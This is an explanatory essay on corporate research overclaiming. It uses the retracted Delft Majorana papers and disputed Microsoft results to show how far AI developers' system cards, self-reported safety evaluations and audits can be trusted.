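# Corporate research overclaiming and how far to trust AI developers' safety assurances

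## What overclaiming is and who checks a company's claims

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish a summary of the results. Most readers cannot rerun these tests, because they lack the test questions, the unreleased versions of the model and the records of whatever else the developer tried. Whether they should believe a developer that reports its newest model passed is partly a question about AI, but it is also part of an older question about how far to trust a company's research on its own product.

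Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly than the claimant's own evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Companies in several industries have announced findings that their own data did not support, and outsiders have investigated a few of those cases closely. The best documented cases concern Majorana particles, which Microsoft's quantum computing programme relies on. Two papers about them were retracted.

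### Error, negligence, selection and fabrication

An inflated result can have at least four causes. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a weapon, when the true figure is 80%. If the scoring script had a bug that a competent team could easily have missed, this is honest error. If the figure looked odd and nobody checked the script, it is negligence. If the team ran five versions of the test and published only the most flattering result, it is selective reporting, which means publishing the results that favour a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. If somebody made the number up, it is fabrication.

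Rules on research misconduct classify these cases largely by the researcher's state of mind. The US Office of Research Integrity, or ORI (2025), which oversees biomedical and behavioural research funded by the US Public Health Service, excludes honest error and differences of opinion from its definition of misconduct, and a finding requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains that a recent revision defines recklessness as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". This definition does not cover a careless researcher who never noticed the risk. KNAW's *Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* has a category between misconduct and minor shortcomings, called "questionable research practices".

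Selective reporting is the hardest of the four to classify. *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (Akrap, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) lists cherry-picking data as misconduct, alongside fabricating it. But a physicist who tests twenty samples and publishes only the cleanest result may sincerely believe the other nineteen samples were badly made.

These distinctions almost entirely determine blame, but they matter much less to a reader deciding whether to rely on the 98%, because the number is equally wrong in all four cases. Journals already take this approach to retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2020) advised journal editors to consider retracting a paper whose findings are clearly unreliable, whether the cause was a major error, such as a miscalculation, or fabrication.

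The cause still matters for predicting the claimant's other results. A bug discredits every result produced with the same script, and a made-up number casts doubt on everything its author has worked on. A habit of selective reporting has the subtler effect of tilting all of a team's results in the same direction, so someone reading many reports from one company cannot expect the errors to cancel out.

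### What can happen to a disputed paper

Criticism from outside usually comes first. At *Nature* and other Springer Nature journals, the formal channel for it is called Matters Arising. A critic submits a comment, the journal sends it to peer reviewers, and the original paper's authors may reply alongside it. Under the publisher's policy, *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*, the comment should reflect what was known when the original paper was written, which leaves little room for objections based on later discoveries.

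Many journals do not accept criticism of papers they have published. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 leading journals and found that 63% accepted such criticism. In physics, 7 of 15 did. Where journals set numerical limits, the median was 1,000 words, submitted within 12 weeks of publication. They also took a random sample of 2,066 articles from the journals that accepted criticism and found that 39 (1.9%) had received any. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Nobody knows how many of the 2,066 articles deserved criticism, so the study cannot show how much warranted criticism was missing. But published critiques are so rare that the absence of one is only weak evidence that a paper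 is sound.

If the editors find the concerns credible but cannot yet decide, they can publish an expression of concern, a notice attached to the paper that warns readers while the question is open. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, a notice is warranted when the concerns are substantial but there is too little information to choose between correction and retraction, or when resolving them will take several months. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* adds cases where the data existed at publication but nobody can produce them now, which matters for old experiments. The editors may later correct or retract the paper, find that it needs no change, or leave the notice in place permanently.

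A correction fixes an error that doesn't change a paper's main conclusion. A retraction withdraws the paper because readers can no longer rely on its conclusions, though the text normally stays online under a watermark. Springer Nature describes retraction as a neutral tool for correcting the literature, but authors seldom experience it that way. Akrap and colleagues argue that the stigma of retraction discourages people from correcting their own work.

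An integrity inquiry, by contrast, examines whether anyone behaved improperly, and the authors' employer normally runs it. UKRIO's *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2017) explains that editors mostly lack access to the evidence, and that journals lack the resources to investigate and are not set up to do so. Editors therefore usually waited for the employer's verdict before retracting. Under the 2025 COPE guidance, an editor who is convinced that a paper is seriously flawed should no longer delay a retraction because an inquiry is unfinished or the authors have not answered. It is unclear whether journals will follow this guidance in practice. Andrew Grey, an Auckland academic who has exposed many unreliable papers, complained to Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision to retract.

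The employer holds the laboratory records and also has a reputation to protect. Akrap and colleagues call such institutions "fundamentally conflicted" and say that inquiries commonly find no misconduct, after which the institution takes no further action and the unreliable paper stands. Their report draws on working groups at a 2024 conference and on its authors' own experience, not on a count of inquiries, and some of those authors had pressed for the Majorana retractions. Even so, a finding of no misconduct does not show that a paper is correct, because papers can be wrong without anyone having committed misconduct.

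### What peer reviewers see

Peer review comes before any of this, and companies often cite publication in a good journal as proof of quality. But referees normally read only the manuscript and perhaps its supplementary material, without seeing the laboratory notebooks, discarded runs or raw data.

*Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 322 journal editors in five disciplines. None of the physics journals in the sample required authors to share data, though only 28 physics editors took part. Of the 210 editors who gave a clear view, 95% would support a reviewer who asked for the raw data. But about one in six of those supporters wanted a compelling reason first, and few at journals without mandatory data sharing would make acceptance depend on authors providing the data.

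Journal policies have tightened somewhat. Since 2018, *Science* has required authors to provide the data shown in a paper in tabular form, and *Nature* asks for a "minimum dataset". Akrap and colleagues report that authors and editors often ignore the *Nature* standard, and that a referee's request for data is still considered unusual in condensed matter physics. Similarly, in medicine, *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* concludes that statistical reviewers cannot vouch that the authors' software did what the paper describes, because journals rarely require data and code.

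Sharing the data behind the figures would not fully solve the problem either. Physicists distinguish *reproducing* a result, or repeating the analysis on the original data, from *replicating* it, or running the experiment again. A figure can be reproducible and still mislead if the authors chose which measurements to include and the full set supports a different conclusion. An outsider can detect that only with the complete record, including the measurements they left out.

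### What AI developers publish

An AI developer's main safety document is the system card, also called a model card or model report. The developer publishes it with a new model to describe the tests, the results, the conclusions drawn from them and the safeguards. A separate safety framework sets out the developer's published rules for which risks it tests and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. For example, if the framework lists help with making a biological weapon as a danger, the developer runs tests meant to show whether the model comes close to providing that help.

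A capability disclosure describes what a model can do, including dangerous things. A safety assurance is the claim that the model, or the developer's handling of it, keeps risk acceptably low. The assurance depends on the disclosure, so a test that understates the model's abilities will also make it look safer than it is.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses the score OpenAI reported for its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which is harder because the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format,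 o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably hit a ceiling, which hid the gain. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so there is no sign of bad faith. But someone who read only the system card would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological tests in three system cards from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against a list of what an outside expert would need to judge them. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one company, and the other seven were met by none. No card gave a sample question or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. None gave full details of elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation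 yields a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety. These cards were among the most detailed then available, and some other companies had published nothing for their leading models. The checklist measures how well tests are reported, and a well-documented test can still be a poor one.

System cards also lack the editorial oversight, however slow, that journal articles receive. Developers publish the cards themselves, so no editor can demand data, attach an expression of concern or retract a card.

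### Who runs the tests

The value of a test result also depends on who produced it. In a first-party or self-reported evaluation, the developer tests its own model and reports the result. In a contracted or second-party evaluation, the developer hires an outside body or gives one access, on privately agreed terms. A third-party evaluation in the strict sense is done by a body that the developer does not control, but developers and researchers often call contracted work "third-party" too.

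Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the resulting trade-off. The company knows its systems best but has a conflict of interest, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for an organisation racing to release it. Outsiders may be free of that conflict, but most work from public information and the public product, so they can seldom tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Private contracts can give outsiders more access, but the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

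Outside testing has still done some good. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, which found problems that developers then fixed. They propose four levels of assurance for future audits. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about their proposal, but less so about their account of who has access to what information.

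Reformers differ in emphasis on how much publication alone can achieve. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, adopt the motto "trust but verify" and begin with rules that make companies publish more, backed by independent checks and protection for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues also want more disclosure, but they stress its limits. For instance, publishing some details of a weapons test would help the wrong people, so someone has to inspect those details in confidence.

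A company usually gains from looking both capable and safe, so it tends to overstate what its models can do and understate the harm they can cause.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence settles how large those errors are. Investigated cases like the Majorana papers show step by step how a claim went beyond its data, but people investigated them because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often that happens. Statistical studies of company-reported results can estimate frequency, but most cover fields such as medicine, which may not resemble AI. Independent retests of capability claims deal with AI directly, but they cover only the models and tests that outsiders can access.

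Close readings of system cards show what a developer left out, but an omission does not mean the model is dangerous. An incident can show that a particular assurance was false, but a year without reported incidents may mean only that nobody noticed or disclosed any. Lawsuits and official investigations can force the release of documents, though many end in settlements that leave the facts in dispute. Researchers can use formal theory to work out when to believe a self-interested report, but their assumptions about what the company wants and knows may not hold for a real company.

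## A full inquiry into the retracted Majorana papers

A team that made its measurements at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published *Quantized Majorana conductance* in *Nature* in 2018 and retracted it in March 2021. Before the retraction, TU Delft asked four physicists from other universities to compare the paper with its data. They also saw measurements the team had never published, so they could trace, plot by plot, how capable researchers with genuine data arrived at a claim that the data did not support.

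### What a Majorana state is and how to look for one

The Italian physicist Ettore Majorana predicted in 1937 that some particles could be their own antiparticles, as Schenk recounts in *De moeizame jacht op Majorana’s*. Nobody has found such an elementary particle, but in 2010 two groups of theorists described how to create something with the same property in a very thin semiconductor wire, by putting the wire in contact with a superconductor and applying a magnetic field. Under the right conditions, an electron's state splits into two halves, called Majorana states, one at each end of the wire. Each is a pattern in the behaviour of many electrons and, unlike a free particle, cannot leave the wire.

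Microsoft wanted to use this splitting to build a quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, and small disturbances from the surroundings easily corrupt most kinds. A pair of Majorana states would hold the information jointly, so a disturbance at one end of the wire could not change it. Engineers would compute by moving the states around one another, which physicists liken to braiding hair, according to Gizmodo's *How Microsoft’s Quantum Boast Went Bust*.

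Experimenters look for a Majorana state by sending electrons through a thin barrier into one end of the wire and measuring the conductance, meaning the current per volt. A state at zero energy produces a peak in conductance at zero voltage. Leo Kouwenhoven's group in Delft reported such peaks in 2012. But ordinary electron states near the end of the wire, known as Andreev bound states, can produce similar peaks, so physicists needed a feature that only a Majorana state would have.

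The height of the peak seemed to be that feature. At very low temperature, theory gives the conductance G at voltage V as

G(V) = (2e²/h) × Γ² / (Γ² + (eV)²)

where e is the electron's charge, h is Planck's constant and Γ measures how strongly the wire couples to the electrons outside. At zero voltage Γ cancels out and the conductance is exactly 2e²/h. Stronger coupling makes the peak wider but no taller. An Andreev peak, by contrast, can have any height between zero and 4e²/h, and the height drifts as experimenters change the settings.

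An Andreev peak can still pass through 2e²/h by coincidence, so one reading at that value proves little. The peak's height has to stay there while the settings change, which gives a flat stretch, or plateau, on a graph. The settings that mattered in the Delft experiment were the magnetic field, the voltage on a "tunnel gate" that controls the barrier, and the voltage on a "super gate" that controls the density of electrons in the wire. *Quantized Majorana Conductance* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, said that only a plateau "robust against variations in all gate voltages and magnetic field strength" could uniquely identify a Majorana state in this kind of experiment, and reported finding one.

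### What the experts found in the plots

The four experts, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues, came from Berlin, Zürich, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their report, *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance” Report from independent experts*, concentrated on device A, the wire behind the Nature paper's central claim. The original researchers supplied data and extra plots on request. The experts spot-checked that the plots matched the raw files but did not try to verify that these were the files originally recorded.

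The team had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 of them extensively and found the plateau in two. The paper disclosed these numbers in its supplementary pages, but not how the team had chosen among the many measurements it made on each device.

In most scans of conductance against magnetic field, the conductance rose to a single maximum near 0.8 tesla and then fell. The maximum ranged from about 0.8 to 1.3 times 2e²/h. Five scans from the same period peaked at 2e²/h, and the paper included the only one of the five in which the conductance dipped and then returned to that value. The experts attributed this to a charge jump, in which a trapped charge near the wire moves and the device suddenly behaves as if its settings had changed. Kouwenhoven, the paper's corresponding author, agreed when they discussed it with him. The jump had stretched an ordinary peak into something that looked like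 a plateau, and the paper showed it next to a simulation with a broad, genuine plateau.

In the scan against tunnel-gate voltage, the published plateau was about 0.35 volts wide, and no other scan showed one as wide or as flat. Several charge jumps had repeatedly reset the device, roughly doubling the plateau's width. The authors had also cut a stretch of about 0.03 volts containing another jump and closed the gap without telling readers. Hao Zhang, the first author, told the experts that sloppy data handling while drafting the figures had made this easier. The experts agreed with the authors that the cut barely affected the interpretation. An unpublished scan was more damaging because it showed a similarly flat stretch at 1.25 times 2e²/h. If the paper had included both scans, readers would have had much less reason to think that 2e²/h was special.

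Another plot was supposed to show that the peak kept its height while the coupling to the wire changed. The authors included only those peaks from the tunnel-gate scan whose height was within a few percent of 2e²/h, so the points lay on a nearly perfect horizontal line. They said they had left out the rest to avoid clutter and had not expected the line to mislead anyone.

For the super gate, the paper showed data at 0.7 and 0.9 tesla, although the tunnel-gate plateau came from 0.8 tesla. The published 0.7 tesla curve rose to 2e²/h at the edge of the plot, where the authors had cropped it. In the full data, the curve continued smoothly through 2e²/h and reached as much as 1.7 times that value. Zhang explained that a charge jump at the cropping point had changed the tunnelling strength, and that the plot was meant to cover only the range where this strength was constant. The experts also examined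 an unpublished scan at 0.8 tesla. At the super-gate voltage used for the other plots, the conductance was changing steeply as it crossed 2e²/h. Kouwenhoven disagreed with them and still saw a plateau in this scan.

The second device added little. The authors had mislabelled the horizontal axis of its main plot, so data that appeared to show stability against the tunnel gate were really measured against the super gate. The experts thought these data might show a plateau, but only over 0.06 volts.

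They concluded that the data might support one of the three necessary kinds of stability, stability against changes in the tunnel gate. The published magnetic-field scan showed only a stretched maximum, and the paper had no super-gate data at the settings where it claimed the plateau.

Even the tunnel-gate plateau was at the wrong height. When the team rechecked their work, they found that they had miscalibrated the conductance by almost 10%, and that the plateau was really at 1.1 times 2e²/h. A Majorana state would have held the conductance at its theoretical value of 2e²/h, so the corrected height is hard to explain that way. It makes sense if the team had tuned the device until its instruments read 2e²/h.

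### How the search produced its own answer

Brouwer and colleagues found no fabrication and no evidence of intent to mislead. They concluded that the authors had "fooled themselves", a phrase they took from a speech by the physicist Richard Feynman, and explained how the search method made this likely.

The team made many wires and moved on from any whose behavior did not roughly match the theory. In a promising wire, they set the magnetic field where the conductance was highest. Because a curve is flat at its top, the conductance there changed little with small changes in the field. They then adjusted the gates until the peak height was 2e²/h, which was usually possible because the height varied from below that value to above it. After that, they scanned finely around that point for plateaus. Any they found would be at 2e²/h, because they had hardly looked anywhere else. The method did not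 require a careful search for plateaus at 0.9 or 1.2 times 2e²/h, which could have shown that 2e²/h was not special.

A failed search did not count against the theory, because the wire might have been bad. Kouwenhoven compared the project to a moon shot, where nobody can doubt your success once you have arrived. But a short flat stretch in a noisy curve is less conclusive than a moon landing, because it can easily be a coincidence.

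The experts considered the devices a big step forward, and they accepted that the wires were too unstable for the team to map every combination of settings. They also wrote that the method could have been sensible for a more dramatic effect. If the conductance had stayed within a few percent of 2e²/h over a sizeable range of all three settings, chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

Testing more devices raises the chance of seeing a false plateau. Suppose that no device contains a Majorana state and that each has an independent 5% chance of showing a false plateau. The chance of at least one false plateau among n devices is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 43% for 11 devices and 95% for 60. The paper reported two plateaus, and the chance of two or more is 10% for 11 devices and 81% for 60.

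The 5% is invented, and the real number of attempts is debatable. Eleven is probably closer than 60, because the team discarded many devices for defects such as failing to conduct, and those could never have shown a plateau. But the team also tried many settings on each device, which could push the chance per device well above 5%. Readers of the paper knew the number of devices, but they could not have estimated the effect of trying many settings without knowing how many scans the team had left out.

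### Who found the problem and what they needed

Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and Vincent Mourik had both worked in Kouwenhoven's group. According to Gizmodo, Frolov began to doubt the result in November 2019, when he could not replicate it. He and Mourik asked the authors for their data and found that the raw measurements did not match the published figures. They reported the mismatch to the authors and *Nature*.

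Nobody could have seen the deleted stretch, the cropped part of the curve or the rival plateau without the raw files. But Brouwer and colleagues thought that a critical and dedicated reader could have spotted the charge jumps, the misleading straight line and the missing super-gate data in print. One of *Nature*'s referees had discussed the plateau with Kouwenhoven, who played down the importance of its width. David Goldhaber-Gordon, one of the four experts, told Gizmodo that very few people have the expertise to catch such errors. Frolov and Mourik had that expertise partly because they had trained in the same laboratory. They were also challenging a much more established scientist who had helped Frolov's career.

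*Nature* attached an expression of concern to the paper in April 2020. QuTech's *Expression of Concern about Quantized Majorana conductance publication* (2020) reproduces the notice, which stated that the authors had alerted the editors to problems in how they had processed the raw data but did not mention that Frolov and Mourik had alerted the authors. QuTech, the quantum research centre where the group worked, is run by TU Delft and the Dutch research organisation TNO. TU Delft's integrity committee began its inquiry that spring and commissioned the expert report, which appeared on 8 March 2021, the same day as the retraction. The retraction came about three years after publication, and the paper carried no formal warning for the first two.

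The authors apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour" and released their data. They also posted a rewritten manuscript, *Large zero-bias peaks in InSb-Al hybrid semiconductor-superconductor nanowire devices* (2021). They removed "quantized" from the title and no longer claimed that they could tell a Majorana state from an ordinary one.

A second *Nature* paper, *Epitaxy of advanced nanowire quantum devices* (2017), was also retracted. It described how to grow cleaner nanowires, an advance that it said "paves the road for the first Majorana braiding experiments". Other papers had cited it 189 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract second Majorana paper from Nature* (2022). Zhang and colleagues had cited it for their statement that they had solved the problems of disorder in earlier wires. The researchers posted the data and a description of several problems in March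 2021, but *Nature* did not publish the retraction until April 2022. Kouwenhoven (2024), in *Perspective on Majorana bound-states in hybrid superconductor-semiconductor nanowires*, writes that the two retractions involved unmentioned corrections for charge jumps, in which the researchers had deleted irregularities and made noisy data look clean.

By then physicists also no longer saw the plateau as decisive evidence. Theorists had shown that ordinary states near a gradual barrier could produce the same plateau, and Kouwenhoven cites later experiments by Zhang's group in Beijing as a sign that this happens in practice. He now accepts that conductance can settle at 2e²/h without the kind of Majorana state a sturdy qubit needs. So even a real plateau would not have proved the 2018 paper's claim.

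### The verdicts on the researchers

The bodies that judged the researchers' conduct disagreed about whether it violated scientific integrity. TU Delft's integrity committee found that it did, and the university's executive board first called the violation "light", according to *LOWI*, an article on Delta, the university's news site. Kouwenhoven and Zhang then took the case to LOWI, the national advisory body on research integrity. LOWI said that there was no such category as a light violation, and it found no violation at all because the researchers had not acted intentionally.

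LOWI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) stated that the shortcomings "could not be regarded as mere errors" and that the researchers had been careless, in one respect culpably so. According to Delta, they were careless in how they selected their data and culpably careless in disregarding certain data. LOWI put full responsibility on Kouwenhoven as supervisor and corresponding author. In June 2022 the executive board adopted LOWI's view and declared both men partly negligent and partly culpably negligent.

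A separate TU Delft inquiry into the 2017 paper ended in November 2023. QuTech's *Timeline retracted Majorana papers* records that the board found that Kouwenhoven was not at fault and that another researcher, whom it did not name, had been negligent. The board dropped the inquiry into several other papers after the person who reported them withdrew the report. QuTech checked additional papers itself and found errors in a few, one of which led to a correction. TU Delft reappointed Kouwenhoven as a professor from March 2024.

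The final verdict on the 2018 paper was "no violation of scientific integrity", although its authors had withdrawn its main claim more than a year earlier. Delta reports that the executive board did not commission an investigation into the research culture at QuTech, so the public knows less about why the researchers acted as they did than about what they did.

### Microsoft's part in the research

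In June 2026 Microsoft was defending newer Majorana results, which other physicists also dispute. According to IT之家's *《自然》刊文再质疑微软量子计算重大突破，双方各执一词* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, Microsoft said that the two retracted papers had not come from its laboratories and that it had not reviewed their data before publication.

The record for the 2018 paper supports this as far as the laboratories go. The preprint credits the Delft team with making the devices, measuring them and analysing the data, and Kouwenhoven writes that TU Delft administered the research throughout.

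But Kouwenhoven had been a Microsoft employee since November 2016. The preprint lists him under both QuTech and "Microsoft Station Q Delft" and gives his Microsoft email address for correspondence. He and Zhang wrote the manuscript. The preprint names Microsoft among its funders, alongside several public bodies, and declares no competing financial interests. According to Kouwenhoven's *Perspective*, Microsoft funded his research "almost completely", paying for three refrigerators and measurement set-ups costing about €3 million and allowing him to hire 20 doctoral students and 10 postdoctoral researchers between 2012 and 2022.

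A university laboratory produced the 2018 result, but a Microsoft employee led the work and helped write the paper, and Microsoft provided most of the funding. The public version of the expert report does not examine whether the company influenced the authors' choice of data, and nothing in it suggests that Microsoft asked for a favourable result. The statement that Microsoft did not review the data is not very reassuring either. Soon after the paper appeared, Julie Love, who directed business development for Microsoft's quantum work, told the BBC to expect a commercial machine from the company "within five years".

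### Kouwenhoven's account of the hype

Kouwenhoven dates the hype to a conference talk in Boston in 2012, where he asked whether his group had seen Majorana particles and answered "a cautious yes". Within a day, news sites around the world reported that scientists had observed the particle. He now wishes he had added that it was far too early for firm conclusions.

In his telling, a dominant view in the field was soon that Majorana states existed and that the next step was to build a qubit. Attention and funding moved to the qubit, and there was "no room for critical voices" who doubted that the states existed. Some theorists had warned early on that disorder or a gradual barrier could produce the same peaks. Kouwenhoven had read several of these papers, but he thought the disorder they assumed was unrealistically large. He also knew that some of his graduate students felt pressure to produce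 impressive results, though he is not aware that it ever directly led anyone to cut corners.

He is most critical of what he calls "hero devices", the few best-performing samples from which the group took many of its published figures. One good example was enough to show an effect was possible, and two convinced the journals it was reproducible. He thinks an occasional paper of this kind is fine, but a whole field of them creates a bubble and encourages confirmation bias. He now thinks the Delft experiments "have shown no solid evidence" for the state the group was looking for, and he apologises to other physicists for the errors and misrepresentation.

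He has a reputation to repair, but much of his account goes against his own interest, which makes those parts easier to believe. He is less critical of himself about openness. He thinks his group did make its data available, though he grants that people can disagree about how much unpublished data researchers should disclose. Much of the evidence against the paper was in the unpublished data.

### New rules at Delft

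TU Delft's executive board asked an internal committee to draw lessons from the affair. TU Delft Integrity Board's *Lessen uit de Majorana-zaak* (2023) recommended extra care over how researchers reach and present breakthroughs when competing internationally. It also recommended that the university's publicity cover doubts and failures as well as successes. The university's 2018 press release had called the Majorana result "definite proof". The committee also proposed that research contracts with outside partners include the national integrity code as standard. It interviewed QuTech staff and members of the integrity committee, but not the accused researchers or the people who had complained about them.

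The most concrete change was in how QuTech handles data. QuTech had followed an open data policy since October 2018, some months after the *Nature* paper came out, and it appointed a data steward in October 2021. A stricter policy that took effect in April 2022 commits it to publishing at least all the raw data behind each published figure and the scripts used to process them.

This minimum requirement would have exposed several of the problems in the 2018 paper. An outsider with the raw file for each figure could have found the deleted stretch, the cropped curve and the points missing from the straight line. But the requirement does not cover scans that never became figures, so it would not have revealed the four ordinary magnetic-field scans, the flat stretch at 1.25 times 2e²/h or the steep super-gate curve at 0.8 tesla. For several of its older Majorana papers, QuTech has also released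 the raw data collected around the published figures, a step it describes as uncommon in science.

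## Outside reanalysis of Majorana results that still stand

Critics have also reanalysed Majorana papers that no journal has retracted. The researchers who wrote these papers reject the criticism, and uninvolved physicists disagree about who is right. For one paper, a university panel examined far more data than the researchers had published. For the others, the main critic used data and code that Microsoft had posted online.

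### The 2020 *Science* paper

Charles Marcus, who then held posts at both Microsoft and the University of Copenhagen, led a team that made semiconductor wires fully surrounded by a superconducting aluminium shell. As the magnetic field along such a wire rises, the shell's superconductivity repeatedly weakens and recovers. According to Frolov and Mourik (2022), who became the main critics of the team's paper, the team claimed that some wires had robust conductance peaks at zero voltage in every second cycle, and interpreted the peaks as evidence of Majorana states.

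*Science* published the paper in March 2020. Scientific American's *Controversial Quantum-Computing Paper Gets a Hefty Correction* describes what followed. Frolov and Mourik asked for all the data, received more of it late that year and concluded that it contradicted the paper's central claims. The university's physics institute investigated and found "no problems with the paper". The editors at *Science* were not satisfied, so they published an expression of concern in July 2021 and asked the university for an independent investigation.

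The university brought in physicists from France, Finland and the United States. They interviewed the researchers and examined data from 60 devices, four of which were in the paper. They found no misconduct and judged that the excluded data did not undermine the paper's main conclusions. But they found that the team's selection of data had led to "conclusions that did not adequately capture the variability of outcomes".

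Much of the dispute is about which range of voltages should count. The team studied the wires in the "tunnelling regime", where the barrier at the end of the wire lets very little current through, and reported signs of Majorana states "throughout" it. Frolov and Mourik argued that the regime was much wider than the range the team had chosen, and that the signs appeared in only a small part of it. Marcus replies that his team chose a narrow range to avoid noise before looking for Majorana states. The order matters because researchers who choose a range after seeing the signs will naturally find them throughout it. The panel thought the team's criteria made "physical sense", but that covering the full range would have given readers a "more faithful" picture.

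Each side cited the parts of the panel's report that supported its position. Retraction Watch's *Science ‘Majorana’ particle paper earns another editor’s note* (2024) quotes a passage faulting the authors for not being "more forthright and explicit" about how many of their devices worked. Marcus objected that the passage came from a longer commentary, not the panel's conclusions. Frolov and Mourik said that none of the additional devices replicated the discovery and that the paper's claims amounted to falsification. They also said three of the panel's four members had conflicts of interest.

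In summer 2025, *Science* lifted the expression of concern, and the authors added a 20-page correction to the paper's supplementary material. Marcus welcomed the decision but regretted that the dispute had taken four years, according to Digital Watch's *Science removes concern from Microsoft quantum paper*. His co-author Saulius Vaitiekėnas told Scientific American that the correction was "not really correcting any errors" and only provided more information. Frolov still wants a retraction and says, "I do not trust this data." Jake Yeston, the responsible editor, said *Science* kept the paper because there was no "clear, community-grounded view that it's obviously wrong". He thought the missing information had been a real problem and that the correction fixed it.

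A paper can meet Yeston's standard without anyone having confirmed its result, and no other group has replicated this one. The closest attempt came from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. According to IFIMAC's *Nontopological Zero-bias Peaks in Full-shell Nanowires Induced by Flux-tunable Andreev States*, a summary from a Madrid physics institute that took part, the researchers used the same kind of wire and found similar peaks, but traced them to ordinary Andreev states. Marcus says this was not an exact replication, partly because the Austrian group prepared the wires with a different chemical. He has offered to supply wires to anyone who wants to try, but so far no one has accepted. He stands by the physics but accepts that one could reasonably conclude these states are too fragile for quantum computers.

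### An automated test for Majorana states

Human choices about which data to trust had caused problems in both Delft and Copenhagen. Microsoft responded with the topological gap protocol, an automated test for the topological phase, the state of matter in which Majorana states appear. *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (Microsoft Quantum, 2025) describes the protocol as identifying this phase "with high confidence and without human bias". In the 2023 paper named in that title, the company's research team reported that several devices had passed.

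The "gap" is a range of energies at which the middle of the wire has no available electron states. It keeps stray low-energy electrons from disturbing the information in the Majorana states. In theory, as the magnetic field increases, the gap closes and then reopens, and the Majorana states exist once it has reopened. The protocol therefore searches for cases where a reopened gap coincides with conductance peaks at both ends of the wire.

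To find a gap, researchers apply a voltage at one end of the wire and measure how the current changes at the other end. The result is called the nonlocal conductance. If there is a gap, hardly anything gets through at low voltage. Real measurements are never exactly zero, so the protocol treats anything below a threshold as zero:

threshold = 0.05 × the largest nonlocal conductance in the scan

This makes the result depend on what else is in the scan. Suppose the largest value is 1.0, so the threshold is 0.05, and the low-voltage signal at the point of interest is 0.04. The signal is below the threshold, so the point counts as having a gap. If the researchers had scanned a narrower range of magnetic fields, in which the largest value was 0.6, the threshold would have been 0.03 and the same point would have counted as having no gap.

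Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, showed that this happens in Microsoft's data. In *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025), he reran the company's code on a device that had passed with a field range of 1.4 to 2.8 tesla. The device failed when he removed the data below 1.8 tesla, even though the region that had passed, near 2 tesla, was still in the scan. Another device failed when he lowered the resolution, because a region must contain at least seven pixels to pass, however large each pixel is. Microsoft's field ranges, voltage ranges and resolutions varied considerably between devices, and even between measurements of the same device. Legg asked why, and whether the company had other, unreported scans.

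Microsoft Quantum replied that a coarse first scan determines where to take the detailed one, and that the rest of the variation came from device drift and the need to keep each measurement to about a day. It says nobody could choose a range in order to pass, because the team analyses the data only after collecting them. It also cut the field range by 0.5 tesla in simulations and found that more than 80% of the passing regions survived. The reply reasonably addresses the suspicion that the team tuned its scans to get a pass. But it also confirms that some passes depend on the range, and outsiders cannot check whether other scans exist.

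### The 8% false discovery rate

Microsoft's main defence is that shifts in individual results don't matter as long as few passes are wrong. It measures this with the false discovery rate, the share of passing regions that are not topological. The team ran the protocol on simulated wires, where it could calculate the right answer, and estimated the rate at below 8%.

The team had found no false passes in these simulations, so the 8% is an upper limit that reflects the number of regions tested. If n regions pass and none of the passes is false, the upper end of the standard 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). In a later check, 39 regions passed with no false passes, and the formula gives 9.0%, which is the limit Microsoft reported.

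Legg found that the code for simulations and the code for real devices used different settings. When he used the real-device setting on the simulations, he found a false positive. Microsoft agreed with both findings, but the false positive was one among about 700 regions, and the limit stayed below 8%.

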